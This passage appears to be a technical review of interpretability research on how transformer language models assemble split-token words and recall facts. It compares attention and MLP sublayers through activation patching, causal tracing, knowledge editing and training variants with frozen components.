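Tokenizers often split a word into fragments, which a language model has to combine before it can use the word's meaning. Lad and colleagues placed this work in the first of their four stages. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter replaced attention outputs and MLP outputs separately while models assembled words, so their experiments can reveal differences between the two sublayers that experiments on whole layers cannot.

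### Split words and canonicity

Llama 2 7B normally reads "shown" as one token, but a researcher can also enter it as two tokens, "sh" and "own" (written "sh|own" below). If the model assembles the word, its state at the last fragment should end up close to its state for the intact word. Busigin and Pinter call this similarity canonicity:

$$c=\cos(x_{\text{split}},\,x_{\text{intact}})$$

Both vectors come from the last token position at layer 30 of 32. At this layer, canonicity best predicted how closely the model's next-token predictions for the split word matched those for the intact word.

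The way a word is split can strongly affect the model's next-token predictions. The split "sh|own" has a canonicity of 0.96 and the same three most likely next tokens as the intact word ("in", "on" and "below"). The split "show|n" has a canonicity of 0.29, and its most likely next token is "ights", as if "n" were the start of "nights". The top prediction matched the intact word's for 78% of splits in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

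### The patching procedure

Each experiment uses one split that the model assembles well, such as "po|or", and one that it assembles badly, such as "err|or":

1. Run the model on "po|or" and save one component's output at the last fragment.
2. Run the model on "err|or", but replace the same component's output with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run as usual, and compare the resulting state with the state for the intact word "poor".

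The patch is not meant to repair "error". It should make the model treat "err|or" more like "poor", which shows how much of the difference between the two words the component's output carries. The measure is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{c_{\text{patched}}-c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}}-c_{\text{failed}}}$$

For one of the main patches, the average similarity to the intact form of the successful word was 0.44 without the patch, 0.69 with it and 0.91 for the successful split. The patch therefore closed (0.69 − 0.44)/(0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap.

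*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this direction denoising. It tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising, which copies an activation from the failed run into the successful one, tests whether the activation is necessary. The two can give different results. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one has no effect, while corrupting either one ruins the answer. Busigin and Pinter used both directions.

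### Two kinds of matched pairs

The two words in each pair share one fragment. In shared-ending pairs, such as "po|or" and "err|or", only the first fragment differs. In shared-beginning pairs, only the last fragment differs, as it would in "po|or" and "po|et". For Llama 2 7B, there were 6,409 shared-ending and 6,254 shared-beginning pairs, and the two words in each pair differed in canonicity by at least 0.30.

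This design controls where the difference enters. In a shared-ending pair, the last position starts with the same embedding in both runs, so any later difference there must have come from the first fragment through attention. In a shared-beginning pair, the last position differs from the start. The largest effects in Llama 2 7B were at layer 1:

| Pairs | Gap closed by attention patch | Gap closed by MLP patch |
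|---|---|---|
| Shared ending (first fragment differs) | 53% | up to 28% |
| Shared beginning (last fragment differs) | 1% | 52% |

Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 carried most of the signal from the first fragment, and one of them, head 27, alone closed 17% of the gap.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure can change the conclusion of a patching study, so Busigin and Pinter also checked next-token predictions. In shared-ending pairs, the attention patch raised agreement with the intact word's top prediction from 3.5% to 27.6%, closing 42% of the gap to the successful split's 60.4%. In shared-beginning pairs, the MLP patch raised agreement from 1.9% to 26.8%, closing 40% of the gap to the successful split's 64.0%. Patches from unrelated words closed only 1% and 2% of these gaps, respectively, so the effect depends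 on which word the patch comes from.

Attention also reads the previous token in ordinary text, so the attention result might be unrelated to assembling words. To test this, Busigin and Pinter patched pairs of two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". These sequences have no one-token form, so they compared the result with the final state of the run that supplied the patch. By this measure, the attention patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words but only 6.2% for the two-word sequences.

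### How far this is a double dissociation

A single process acting with unequal strength cannot produce these four numbers, because 53 × 52 would then have to equal 1 × 28. Attention also has the larger effect on one type of pair and the MLP on the other, which is formally a double dissociation. However, the experiment's design produces part of this pattern.

The 1% result is the weakest evidence of the four. In shared-beginning pairs, attention reads the same first fragment in both runs, so its outputs are nearly identical. Their average cosine similarity was 0.948, and for head 27 it was 0.998, compared with 0.144 for words with different first fragments. Replacing a vector with a near copy of itself cannot change much, so the 1% doesn't show that the model can assemble these words without attention, which still has to bring "po" to the last position.

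The architecture also guarantees part of the attention result, because only attention can carry the first fragment's identity to the last position, but it does not guarantee that one layer and a few heads carry most of that information. The MLP result in shared-beginning pairs is more informative. Patching the MLP output moves the final state more than halfway towards the other word, even though the wrong ending's embedding remains in the residual stream. The MLP must therefore write something that later layers depend on heavily.

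An MLP patch in a shared-ending pair can carry attention's signal, so the 28% may not mean that the MLP can partly do attention's job. In a hypothetical circuit by Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP neuron responds to the two together by predicting "Prize". Patching in the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because that output already reflects what the head did.

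Patching the layer-1 MLP's output restores about half as much as patching attention's output. The two should restore about the same amount if the MLP were the only component that used attention's signal, so some of the signal probably reaches later components directly. Path patching, which changes an output only in the input to one chosen later component, could test this.

### Which claims the result damages

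The result suggests that attention and the MLP are not interchangeable in this process, since attention supplies the earlier fragment and the MLP combines it with the local one. But only a replacement test could show whether attention could learn to combine the fragments.

Patching attention outputs and patching MLP outputs rank the conditions in opposite orders. This counts against the strict version of shared integration, which predicts the same order for both. But the model assembles a word in both types of pair, and only the fragment that varies is different, so the result is evidence of two steps within one process rather than two separate abilities. A component-general account is compatible with two steps if it requires only that both contribute to one gradual build-up of information.

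The weaker claims are unaffected. Both sublayers add vectors to the same stream, as the architecture requires. Both patches move the state towards the same intact word and improve agreement with its predictions, as we would expect if the sublayers shared an objective. The experiment did not test for a shared objective directly, because it did not compare either output with the gradient of the loss.

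### Twelve models and gradual assembly

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments in twelve models from eight families, with 4,407 to 12,663 pairs per model. They patched the residual stream at the first fragment's position, one layer at a time, to find out when attention reads that fragment. The layer where patching stopped helping shows when attention had finished reading. They then copied MLP outputs from failed runs into successful ones and measured the damage. In every model, the damage was greatest while attention was finishing its reading or just afterwards.

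The number of layers involved depended on how the model represents position. Some models add a learned vector for each absolute position to the embedding. Others use rotary encoding (RoPE) or ALiBi, which make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last fragment's whole state closes at least 80% of the gap in shared-ending pairs:

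| Position encoding | Models | Two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | Layers 1–3 | Layers 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | Layers 5–10 | Layers 11–17 |

In GPT-2 XL, patching the whole state after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, and the share closed did not reach 80% until layer 7. This looks much more like gradual integration than the Llama result does. The curves average over thousands of pairs, though, so individual pairs could still change in sudden steps.

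The training data and tokenizer do not seem to explain the difference. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share both, but GPT-J reached 80% at layer 1 and GPT-Neo only at layer 5. GPT-J uses rotary encoding, while GPT-Neo uses learned positions. Busigin and Pinter suggest that models with learned positions first need several layers to work out which token comes directly before another. They have not tested this explanation.

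An analysis of GPT-2's smallest version complicates the explanation. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied its first attention layer from the weights alone. The input there is a token vector $e$ plus a position vector $p$, so without biases and normalisation the attention score splits into four parts:

$$(e_i+p_i)W_{QK}(e_j+p_j)^{\top}=e_iW_{QK}e_j^{\top}+p_iW_{QK}p_j^{\top}+e_iW_{QK}p_j^{\top}+p_iW_{QK}e_j^{\top}$$

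Here $W_{QK}$ is the product of the query and key matrices. In one head, when the current token is "iens", the part that compares tokens is larger for "sap", which would complete "sapiens", than for any other of the 50,257 possible tokens. Position information, including a part that comes from the biases, favours nearby tokens. The first layer of a model with learned positions can therefore favour a matching fragment close by. But favouring nearby tokens is less precise than selecting the previous one. Kamoda and colleagues also examined only where heads attend, not what they output or what the MLP does with that output.

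Longer words give further evidence of gradual assembly. In Llama 2 7B, the 80% mark came at layer 2 for two-fragment words and layer 6 for six-fragment words. The third fragment added about three layers, and each later fragment added less than one. Each fragment in the middle of a word passes information along within a window of two or three layers, which starts about one layer after the previous fragment's window. Corrupting all the middle positions together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. In the five-fragment words, this drop was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting each position separately, so the middle positions partly compensate for one another.

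The MLP's contribution is also graded. When Busigin and Pinter changed the strength of its output, canonicity varied smoothly. They conclude that the MLP applies a continuous transformation to attention's signal and the local embedding. But scaling an output mainly tests how later layers respond to it, so the smooth curve is weaker evidence of how the MLP computes that output.

These results show that word assembly can be spread over many layers, as gradual integration predicts, even when attention and MLP sublayers contribute to it differently. The component-general account tends to combine the question of whether assembly is gradual with the question of whether both types of sublayer contribute in the same way.

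### Predicting success from early layers

If early layers do most of the assembly, their states should reveal whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a probe that uses a single direction, the difference between the average state of successful splits and that of failed ones:

$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{successful}}-\mu_{\text{failed}}\rVert}$$

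At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, this probe ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% of the time for words in sentences. With shuffled labels, it performed at chance. A direction learned from isolated words scored 91% on different words in sentences.

Across the twelve models, the scores for isolated words ranged from about 76% to 94%. These figures overstate how well the probe would do on all splits, because the test used only the fifths with the highest and lowest canonicity. The probe reads the whole residual stream, so only the patches provide evidence for separate roles.

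### Earlier accounts of word assembly

Earlier work had suggested that MLP layers combine tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons in early layers of Pythia 1B that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to either word when it appears in other pairs. This shows that MLP neurons detect combinations, but not how much a word's final representation depends on those neurons.

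In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed that attention gathers a word's fragments and MLP layers then retrieve the whole word, the two steps that Busigin and Pinter later tested. Working mainly with Llama 2 7B, they split one-token words into fragments and compared the model's hidden states with its input embeddings, using a version of the logit lens. At layer 15, the original word was the closest match for more than 80% of splits.

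To test the MLP's role, they removed the MLP updates from which the lens could recover the whole word, about 5% of layers for each word. The share of words that the lens could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing random updates had almost no effect. This test is partly circular, because they used the same lens to select the updates and to measure the effect of removing them. Another test avoids this problem by asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names are split across tokens. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the updates that contained the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones.

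The evidence for attention was weaker. In the first few layers, the last fragment of a two-fragment word attended more to the first fragment than an ordinary word did to its predecessor. In later layers, it attended less. But attention weights alone don't show what information a head moves or whether the result depends on it. Replacing attention outputs in matched pairs provided that causal evidence.

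The two studies also report different timings because they measure different things. Patching places most of the word assembly at layer 1, while the lens detects words several layers later. A patch at layer 1 succeeds if the state contains enough information for later layers to finish assembling the word, whereas the lens succeeds only when the state itself resembles the word's embedding.

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the current and previous tokens from each hidden state. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last fragment of a word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at most other tokens. They interpret this "erasure" as a trace of the model combining the fragments into one unit.

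The probes cannot show whether attention or the MLP caused the drop, and the information may have changed format without disappearing. Erasure was also an unreliable way to list the units that a model recognises. On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences it picked out in Llama 2 were multi-token words or names, compared with only about 5% in Llama 3, which has a larger token vocabulary.

### Words and languages outside the matched pairs

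The matched design makes the causal test more precise but covers fewer words. Every test word must have a one-token form to serve as the reference, which excludes the rare words and names that tokenizers normally split. Kaplan and colleagues studied such words by inserting the last fragment's state into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The model reproduced the full word from at least one layer in 77.4% of cases. It failed on the rest, so it may not form a single representation for every word. We can't tell from Busigin and Pinter's results whether the words it does reproduce go through the same two steps.

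The experiments also used only English words, and English may be an easy case. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split prompts into tokens in unusual ways in 27 languages. Compared with normal splitting, average performance fell by about 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B. Performance fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi measured answers, not activations, so the losses could come from attention failing to gather the fragments, from MLP layers failing to combine them, or from both.

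## Tracing factual recall and other tasks to components

To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", a model has to use a fact that isn't in the prompt. In the standard account, which comes from work on GPT models in 2022 and 2023, early MLP layers retrieve stored information about the Space Needle, and late attention moves the answer to the end of the prompt. Later tests on other model families support much of this account, but in some models early attention seems to matter at least as much as the MLP layers.

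### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find the states on which a recalled fact depends. It is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
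3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back a clean value at one position, such as an MLP output, and records how far the probability recovers.

The noise is typically three times the normal spread of subject embeddings. Restoring a single layer's attention or MLP output has little effect, so researchers restore about ten neighbouring layers at once.

In GPT models, MLP outputs mattered most in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle", while attention outputs mattered most in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt, "of". Meng and colleagues interpreted the MLP layers at the early site as a memory that looks up a name and returns its attributes, which is similar to Geva and Schuster's key-value description.

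The architecture explains part of this pattern. Information computed at "Needle" can reach "of" only through attention, so some later attention had to matter. The early MLP effect is more informative, because the model could instead have copied the name to "of" and retrieved the fact there. But an MLP layer's clean output also reflects information that attention brought to that layer, such as the word "Space". Restoring ten MLP outputs therefore doesn't show that the MLP layers produced the fact alone. Finding these two sites also doesn't establish a double dissociation, which requires two tasks.

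Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. For each model, Park and Jo used only the facts from Meng and colleagues' set of 1,209 that the model could already recall. They applied the gap-closed measure from the word-assembly experiments to the probability of the correct answer.

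Both sites appeared in all four models. At the early site, the largest effect was 65–86% of the gap in LLaMA and 69–77% in Qwen, depending on how confident the model was. It was only 17–31% in LLaDA and 34–53% in Dream, and the difference remained when Park and Jo compared facts on which the models were similarly confident. They conclude that the diffusion models recall facts at the same place but spread recall over more layers and positions. The early MLP site is therefore not specific to next-token prediction, although Dream is not independent evidence, because its training started from Qwen's weights.

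### Three steps of recall

Causal tracing shows which states matter, but not when information moves between positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied this in 2023 with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another over a range of layers. If blocking attention from "of" to "Space Needle" ruins the answer only in certain layers, the model must move the necessary information there. They divided recall into three steps:

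1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add attributes of the subject to the state at its last token. For the Space Needle, these might include "tower", "tourist" and "Seattle".
2. **Relation transfer.** Attention brings information about the relation, "is in the city of", to the last position.
3. **Extraction.** In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position take the attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject.

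Enrichment is spread over many layers rather than depending on one decisive MLP layer, so this step fits gradual integration. The overall account is still component-specific, because MLP layers do most of the enrichment and attention does the transfer and extraction. But Geva and colleagues found that the extracting heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights. Attention therefore stores some factual knowledge as well as moving it, so the division between the components is not strict.

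### Where an edit works

If early MLP layers store a fact, changing their weights should change it. Knowledge-editing methods based on causal tracing do this by treating an MLP layer's output matrix as a memory. With $k$ for the neuron activations at the last subject token and $v$ for the vector that the layer writes, they look for a change $\Delta$ such that

$$kW_{\mathrm{out}}=v\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad k(W_{\mathrm{out}}+\Delta)\approx v^*$$

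where $v^*$ is a vector that makes the model give a new answer, for example "Boston". Such edits often work, which seems to confirm that causal tracing found the stored fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues challenged this inference in 2023, when they found that causal tracing did not predict which layers were best to edit. One possible reason is that the editing method finds $v^*$ by gradient descent, adjusting the vector until the model gives the new answer. A strong enough vector may override the old fact from a layer that never stored it, so a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer but not that it stored the fact.

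Park and Jo found a closer but still unreliable match when they moved a four-layer editing window through each diffusion model and compared editing success with the tracing results. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA, but in Dream the two patterns diverged after the early to middle layers. Edits succeeded over a broad range of layers in both models, and they chose where to edit by testing directly.

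Another study examined whether a model can use an edited fact in further reasoning. Suppose an edit changes the nationality of the football manager Fernando Santos. The model should then also change its answer when someone asks for the head of state of his country. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, traced the circuit for such two-step questions, including both attention and MLP modules, and edited only the weights inside it. On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, they compared this with three other choices of weights:

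| Weights that the edit could change | Correct on the edited fact | Correct on multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Traced circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| All modules | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| All MLP layers | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random edges, equal in number to the circuit | 26.4% | 15.1% |

Location clearly mattered, since editing the traced circuit worked much better than editing a random selection of the same size. Zhao and colleagues infer that an edit has to change the attention that carries a fact as well as the MLP layers that store it, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it has no condition that edits only attention or only the MLP layers inside the circuit. Editing every module, including attention, was also far less accurate than editing the circuit, so part of the benefit may come from changing fewer weights.

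### Early attention in Qwen models

The early work covered only GPT models. Choe, Cho and colleagues extended it to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). For each model, they took 100 facts it recalled correctly and ran three tests at the last subject token.

The first test was restoration, as in causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, early MLP outputs had the largest effects, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen, early attention outputs had large effects, mostly in the fourth layer.

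The second test, severing, starts from a restored state but sets either the attention or the MLP output back to its corrupted value. If the restored effect depends on that output, it should shrink. The researchers severed the layers where each type's effects had been most concentrated:

| Model | Effect lost after severing attention | Effect lost after severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
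| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek distilled from Qwen (1.5B) | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the Qwen-based models depend on MLP layers as the others do. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention because information can take another route when one attention layer fails. They therefore ran a third test, a knockout that sets the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens related to the subject. This count fell sharply in the Qwen-based models when early attention layers were blocked, whereas in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B it fell sharply when early MLP layers were blocked.

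The tests may conflict for another reason. "Space Needle" has several tokens, and the noise corrupts all of them. A clean attention output at "Needle" brings back information from "Space", and the MLP layers can then retrieve the fact. Restoring attention would therefore have a large effect even if the MLP layers did the retrieval. Severing attention would have little effect if attention had already gathered the name by the restored layer. On this reading, early attention in Qwen combines the subject's tokens, as it does for split words, and the MLP layers still retrieve the fact. Choe and colleagues also suggest that how a model tokenizes subjects might explain the difference. Comparing one-token subjects with longer ones in the same model would test this.

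Other results also weaken the claim that attention takes over. In restoration tests across the larger set of Qwen models, attention and MLP layers contributed jointly. Park and Jo also found an early attention effect in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but ranked it second to the MLP effect.

Results also vary within model families. Early attention had a large effect in GPT-2 Large but not in the small and medium versions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the restoration test pointed to the MLP layers, but the knockout test pointed to attention. DeepSeek models generally resembled the model from which they were distilled in the restoration test, so the pattern seems to survive later training. The evidence therefore supports an early stage at the subject in which MLP layers usually matter, but attention's contribution to that stage varies between models and tests.

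### Division of labour among attention heads

All attention heads follow the same equation, so differences between them show how much one component type can vary in function. The clearest historical examples are the two-head induction circuit and Wang and colleagues' name circuit, which completes the sentences about Mary and John. In both circuits, different heads perform different steps, and later heads rely on the output of earlier ones. Induction heads also help detect the repeated name in the name circuit, so one head can serve several tasks.

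Both tasks have clearly defined steps, which may make separate roles easier to find. Zhao and colleagues looked for roles in the two-step factual questions, where the model has to get from Fernando Santos to Portugal, which they call the bridge entity, and then to Portugal's head of state. In the corrupted prompt, Lionel Messi replaces Santos, which changes both the country and the head of state.

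They patched each of GPT-2 Large's 720 heads in turn, copying its output from the clean run into the corrupted one. For each head, they measured two effects over 100 cases. The first was how much the patch restored the bridge entity, and the second was how much it restored the final answer, both as a share of the gap between logit differences. They kept the 54 heads for which at least one effect reached 1%, and assigned a head to one role if its effect there was more than twice the other:

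| Role | Heads | Median layer (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the bridge entity | 14 | 23 |
| Both | 31 | not given |
| Mainly the final answer | 9 | 31 |

The eight-layer difference between the specialised groups was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). If all heads contributed to one process and differed only in strength, the ratio between a head's two effects would be the same for every head. The two specialised groups contradict this if their small effects are reliable. But 31 of the 54 selected heads (57%) affected both steps, so most do not fit a strict division. Zhao and colleagues describe the roles as biases rather than separate modules.

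The exact counts depend on the cutoffs. A head with effects of 1.9% and 1% counts as shared, while one with effects of 1.1% and 0.5% counts as specialised. The two effects also come from different prompts, the bridge effect from a one-step question about Santos's citizenship and the final effect from the full question. A head that restores "Portugal" in the one-step question may not do the same while the model answers the full one, so the bridge heads may not perform an intermediate step of two-step reasoning.

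Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, found a clearer separation by depth. They gave the 80-layer Llama-3.1 70B examples that pair a description with a word, followed by a new description. For "Earth's natural satellite", the model should answer "moon". With 24 examples, it answered correctly 88% of the time.

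They then corrupted the descriptions in the examples, the words in the examples or the new description (the query), and restored one head at a time. Heads that repaired damaged examples were in layers 17–40, and many responded to damage to both descriptions and words. Heads that repaired a damaged query were later, around layers 33–42, with a last group in layers 79–80 that may turn the result into a word. The heads' attention was consistent with these roles. Important heads before layer 38 mostly attended to the examples, while those after about layer 40 attended more to the query and the end of the prompt.

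These heads also seem to contribute to a common result. Xu and colleagues identified a subspace of the residual stream that stays similar from the middle to the late layers. Near layer 40, restoring only the part of the state inside this subspace closed 91% of the gap after damage to the descriptions, 88% after damage to the words and 98% after damage to the query. Restoring a random subspace of the same size closed much less of the gap. The important early and middle heads also wrote more strongly along the subspace than other heads.

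The heads' shared subspace is more informative than the fact that they all write to the residual stream, because the subspace is a specific target that training produced. It suggests that heads can divide the labour, reading different parts of the context at different depths, and still gradually build one representation. The study did not trace the MLP layers' contributions, so it cannot show whether they write to the same subspace. Removing the subspace harmed performance without destroying it, so the model has other routes to the answer.

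### MLP layers that many tasks share

Shared components are easier to find among MLP layers. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested language form, such as subject-verb agreement, and five tested reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a capital city.

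They treated heads and MLP layers as nodes, estimated the importance of each edge between them, and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The average circuit contained between 0.7% and 3% of all edges, depending on the task. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges in both by the number in at least one.

The median overlap between circuits in the study was 0.11, which is the overlap between two 100-edge circuits that share 20 edges (20 shared out of 180 distinct edges). Most tasks therefore used largely different edges. However, every circuit contained every MLP layer, and most edges common to all tasks connected one MLP layer to another. Hanna and colleagues call these edges, which ran through the whole depth of the models, an MLP backbone. Excluding this backbone cut each circuit to half its size or less, but lowered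 the median overlap only to 0.10.

The size of the units explains some of this result. An MLP layer is a single node with thousands of neurons, and one important edge is enough to put the whole layer in a circuit. Attention is divided into many heads, and each head needs its own important edge to be included. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) gives the same reason for the high importance it measured for MLP layers. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from neurons, the overlap between tasks was generally low.

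Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied individual MLP neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest estimated importance. Tasks from the four domains relied on many of the same middle and late layers, but mostly on different neurons within them. On average, the selected neurons overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

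The contrast was sharper when Han and colleagues replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with values from an alternative prompt and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they did not. Replacing the activations of language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the finer groups.

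An MLP layer can thus belong to every circuit while different neurons inside it serve different tasks. But even if two tasks shared every neuron, this would not show that MLP layers and attention share a mechanism, because overlap between circuits measures how often the model reuses a component, not what the component does. For example, if ten tasks all needed one attention head that copies names and one MLP layer that retrieves facts, both components would appear in all ten circuits, although they do different jobs.

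To show that attention and MLP layers share a mechanism, a study would have to compare them directly, for example by showing that they write the same information or that patching them ranks tasks in the same way. The backbone result is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because MLP layers took part in every task while heads were more selective, but this difference could arise because an MLP layer is a larger unit than a head. The neuron results are evidence for double dissociations within a single component type. Together with the different roles of attention heads, they suggest that component type is too coarse to describe much of the division of labour in these models.

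### Corrupted inputs and contrasting prompts

The evidence also depends on how researchers disrupt the model. In causal tracing, the noisy embeddings don't match any real token, so later layers may receive states that never occurred in training. Setting an output to zero has the same problem. Hanna and colleagues explain that a component's normal output is seldom zero, so a drop in performance may come from the unusual state rather than the loss of useful information. Replacing the output with its average is milder but can still produce an unusual state. This matters for the Qwen results because the restoration test used noise and the knockout used zeros.

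Zhao and colleagues avoided both by swapping in a real name, such as Messi for Santos. The choice of replacement determines which components patching can find, because it reveals only those whose outputs differ between the two prompts. In a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", the model should complete the second year with a number above 42. An earlier study had used "01" in place of "42" as the contrast. But "01" still requires a comparison, because a war that began in 1801 could not have ended in 1800. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads for comparing numbers stayed important with "01" as the contrast and became less important with "00". They measured this with an attribution method and inferred that patching results also vary with the chosen contrast.

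### Probabilities and logits

Tracing studies also differ in how they measure recovery. Park and Jo used the probability of the correct answer, while Zhao and colleagues used the difference between two logits. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) also uses a logit difference, such as the one between "Virginia" and "Milan" for the location of Virginia State Route 33.

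The choice can reverse the ranking of two components. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and the correct one leads by 4 logits in the clean run and trails by 4 in the corrupted run. Patching component A restores the full 4-logit lead on one prompt in three and has no effect on the others. Patching component B reduces the deficit to 1 logit on every prompt.

| Average gap closed | Component A | Component B |
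|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 33% | 38% |
| Probability | 33% | 26% |

B looks more important when effects are measured in logits, and A looks more important when they are measured in probabilities, although the model's behaviour is the same in both rows. A comparison between attention and MLP outputs is safer if their ranking is the same on both measures and the effects are reported for individual prompts as well as on average.

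### When attribution and patching disagree

Attribution methods divide credit among components without changing the run. Ferrando and Voita's method starts from the final state and works backwards, keeping only the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold. The connections that remain are the information flow routes. If a state $y$ is the sum of several vectors $z_j$, each vector's importance depends on how close it lies to the sum:

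$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j,y)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A component's importance is its proximity divided by the total of all the proximities. Suppose three components write (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which add up to (2, 1). The first two each have a proximity of 1, and the third has a proximity of 0. Attribution therefore assigns the third component zero importance, even though it suppresses the first entry of the sum. Ablation would detect this effect, because removing the component would change the sum to (3, 1).

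Attribution and patching agreed on many heads. On the sentences about Mary and John, the information flow routes in GPT-2 small largely consisted of heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also included heads that were active in almost every sentence but missing from that circuit. Most of these disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. Attribution had found everything that contributed to the prediction, including components that patching left out because they did not distinguish the task from its contrast. Finding the routes was also about 100 times faster, taking 5 seconds for a batch of sentences on which an automated patching method needed 8 minutes.

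Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, but the disagreement affects claims about component types. Patching cannot detect a component that works the same way in both prompts, so it may miss much of the general processing that a component-general account describes. Agreement is not conclusive either, because self-repair can hide a component's role and several explanations can pass the same test.

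Small technical choices can also affect which components an attribution method finds. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can find MLP neurons that earlier work had identified as causally important. Its method ranked these neurons very highly with one setting of the optimiser that fits the attributions, but did no better than chance with another. The results also varied more between tasks when the method set activations to zero. So a component's absence from such a ranking is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

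## Training models with components removed, frozen or redesigned

Researchers use patching and attribution to study models that are already trained. They can also change a transformer's design before training and test what it still learns. This shows whether a model of that design needs a particular component at all, whereas ablation measures how much an existing model relies on it.

Ablating a component and training a model without it can give different results because training lets the other components adapt. Suppose a model uses one MLP layer to detect the ends of sentences. Ablating that layer might ruin the model's punctuation, but a model trained without the layer could learn to detect sentence endings with an attention head and punctuate just as well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) points out that self-repair also affects ablation scores.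 Self-repair happens with fixed weights, however, whereas training can change all of them.

If a model learns a task without a component, the task doesn't require that component. Failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the missing function, the smaller number of parameters or a design that is harder to train.

### Frozen and random components

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared a standard transformer with three variants in which some parts kept their random starting values:

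- **Frozen-QK** never trains the query and key matrices. Its attention weights still depend on the text, because the vectors that these matrices read depend on the text.
- **Frozen-MLP** never trains the MLP layers.
- **MixiT** replaces the attention weights with a fixed random matrix, so each position always mixes the other positions in the same proportions. The value matrices and MLP layers still learn.

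They trained separate models for each task and tuned the training settings for each variant. The first five rows below give accuracy, and the last two give next-token loss in nats, where lower is better. A dash means the study gives no result.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from a list | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Chained retrieval | 100% | 100% | 97% | 49% |
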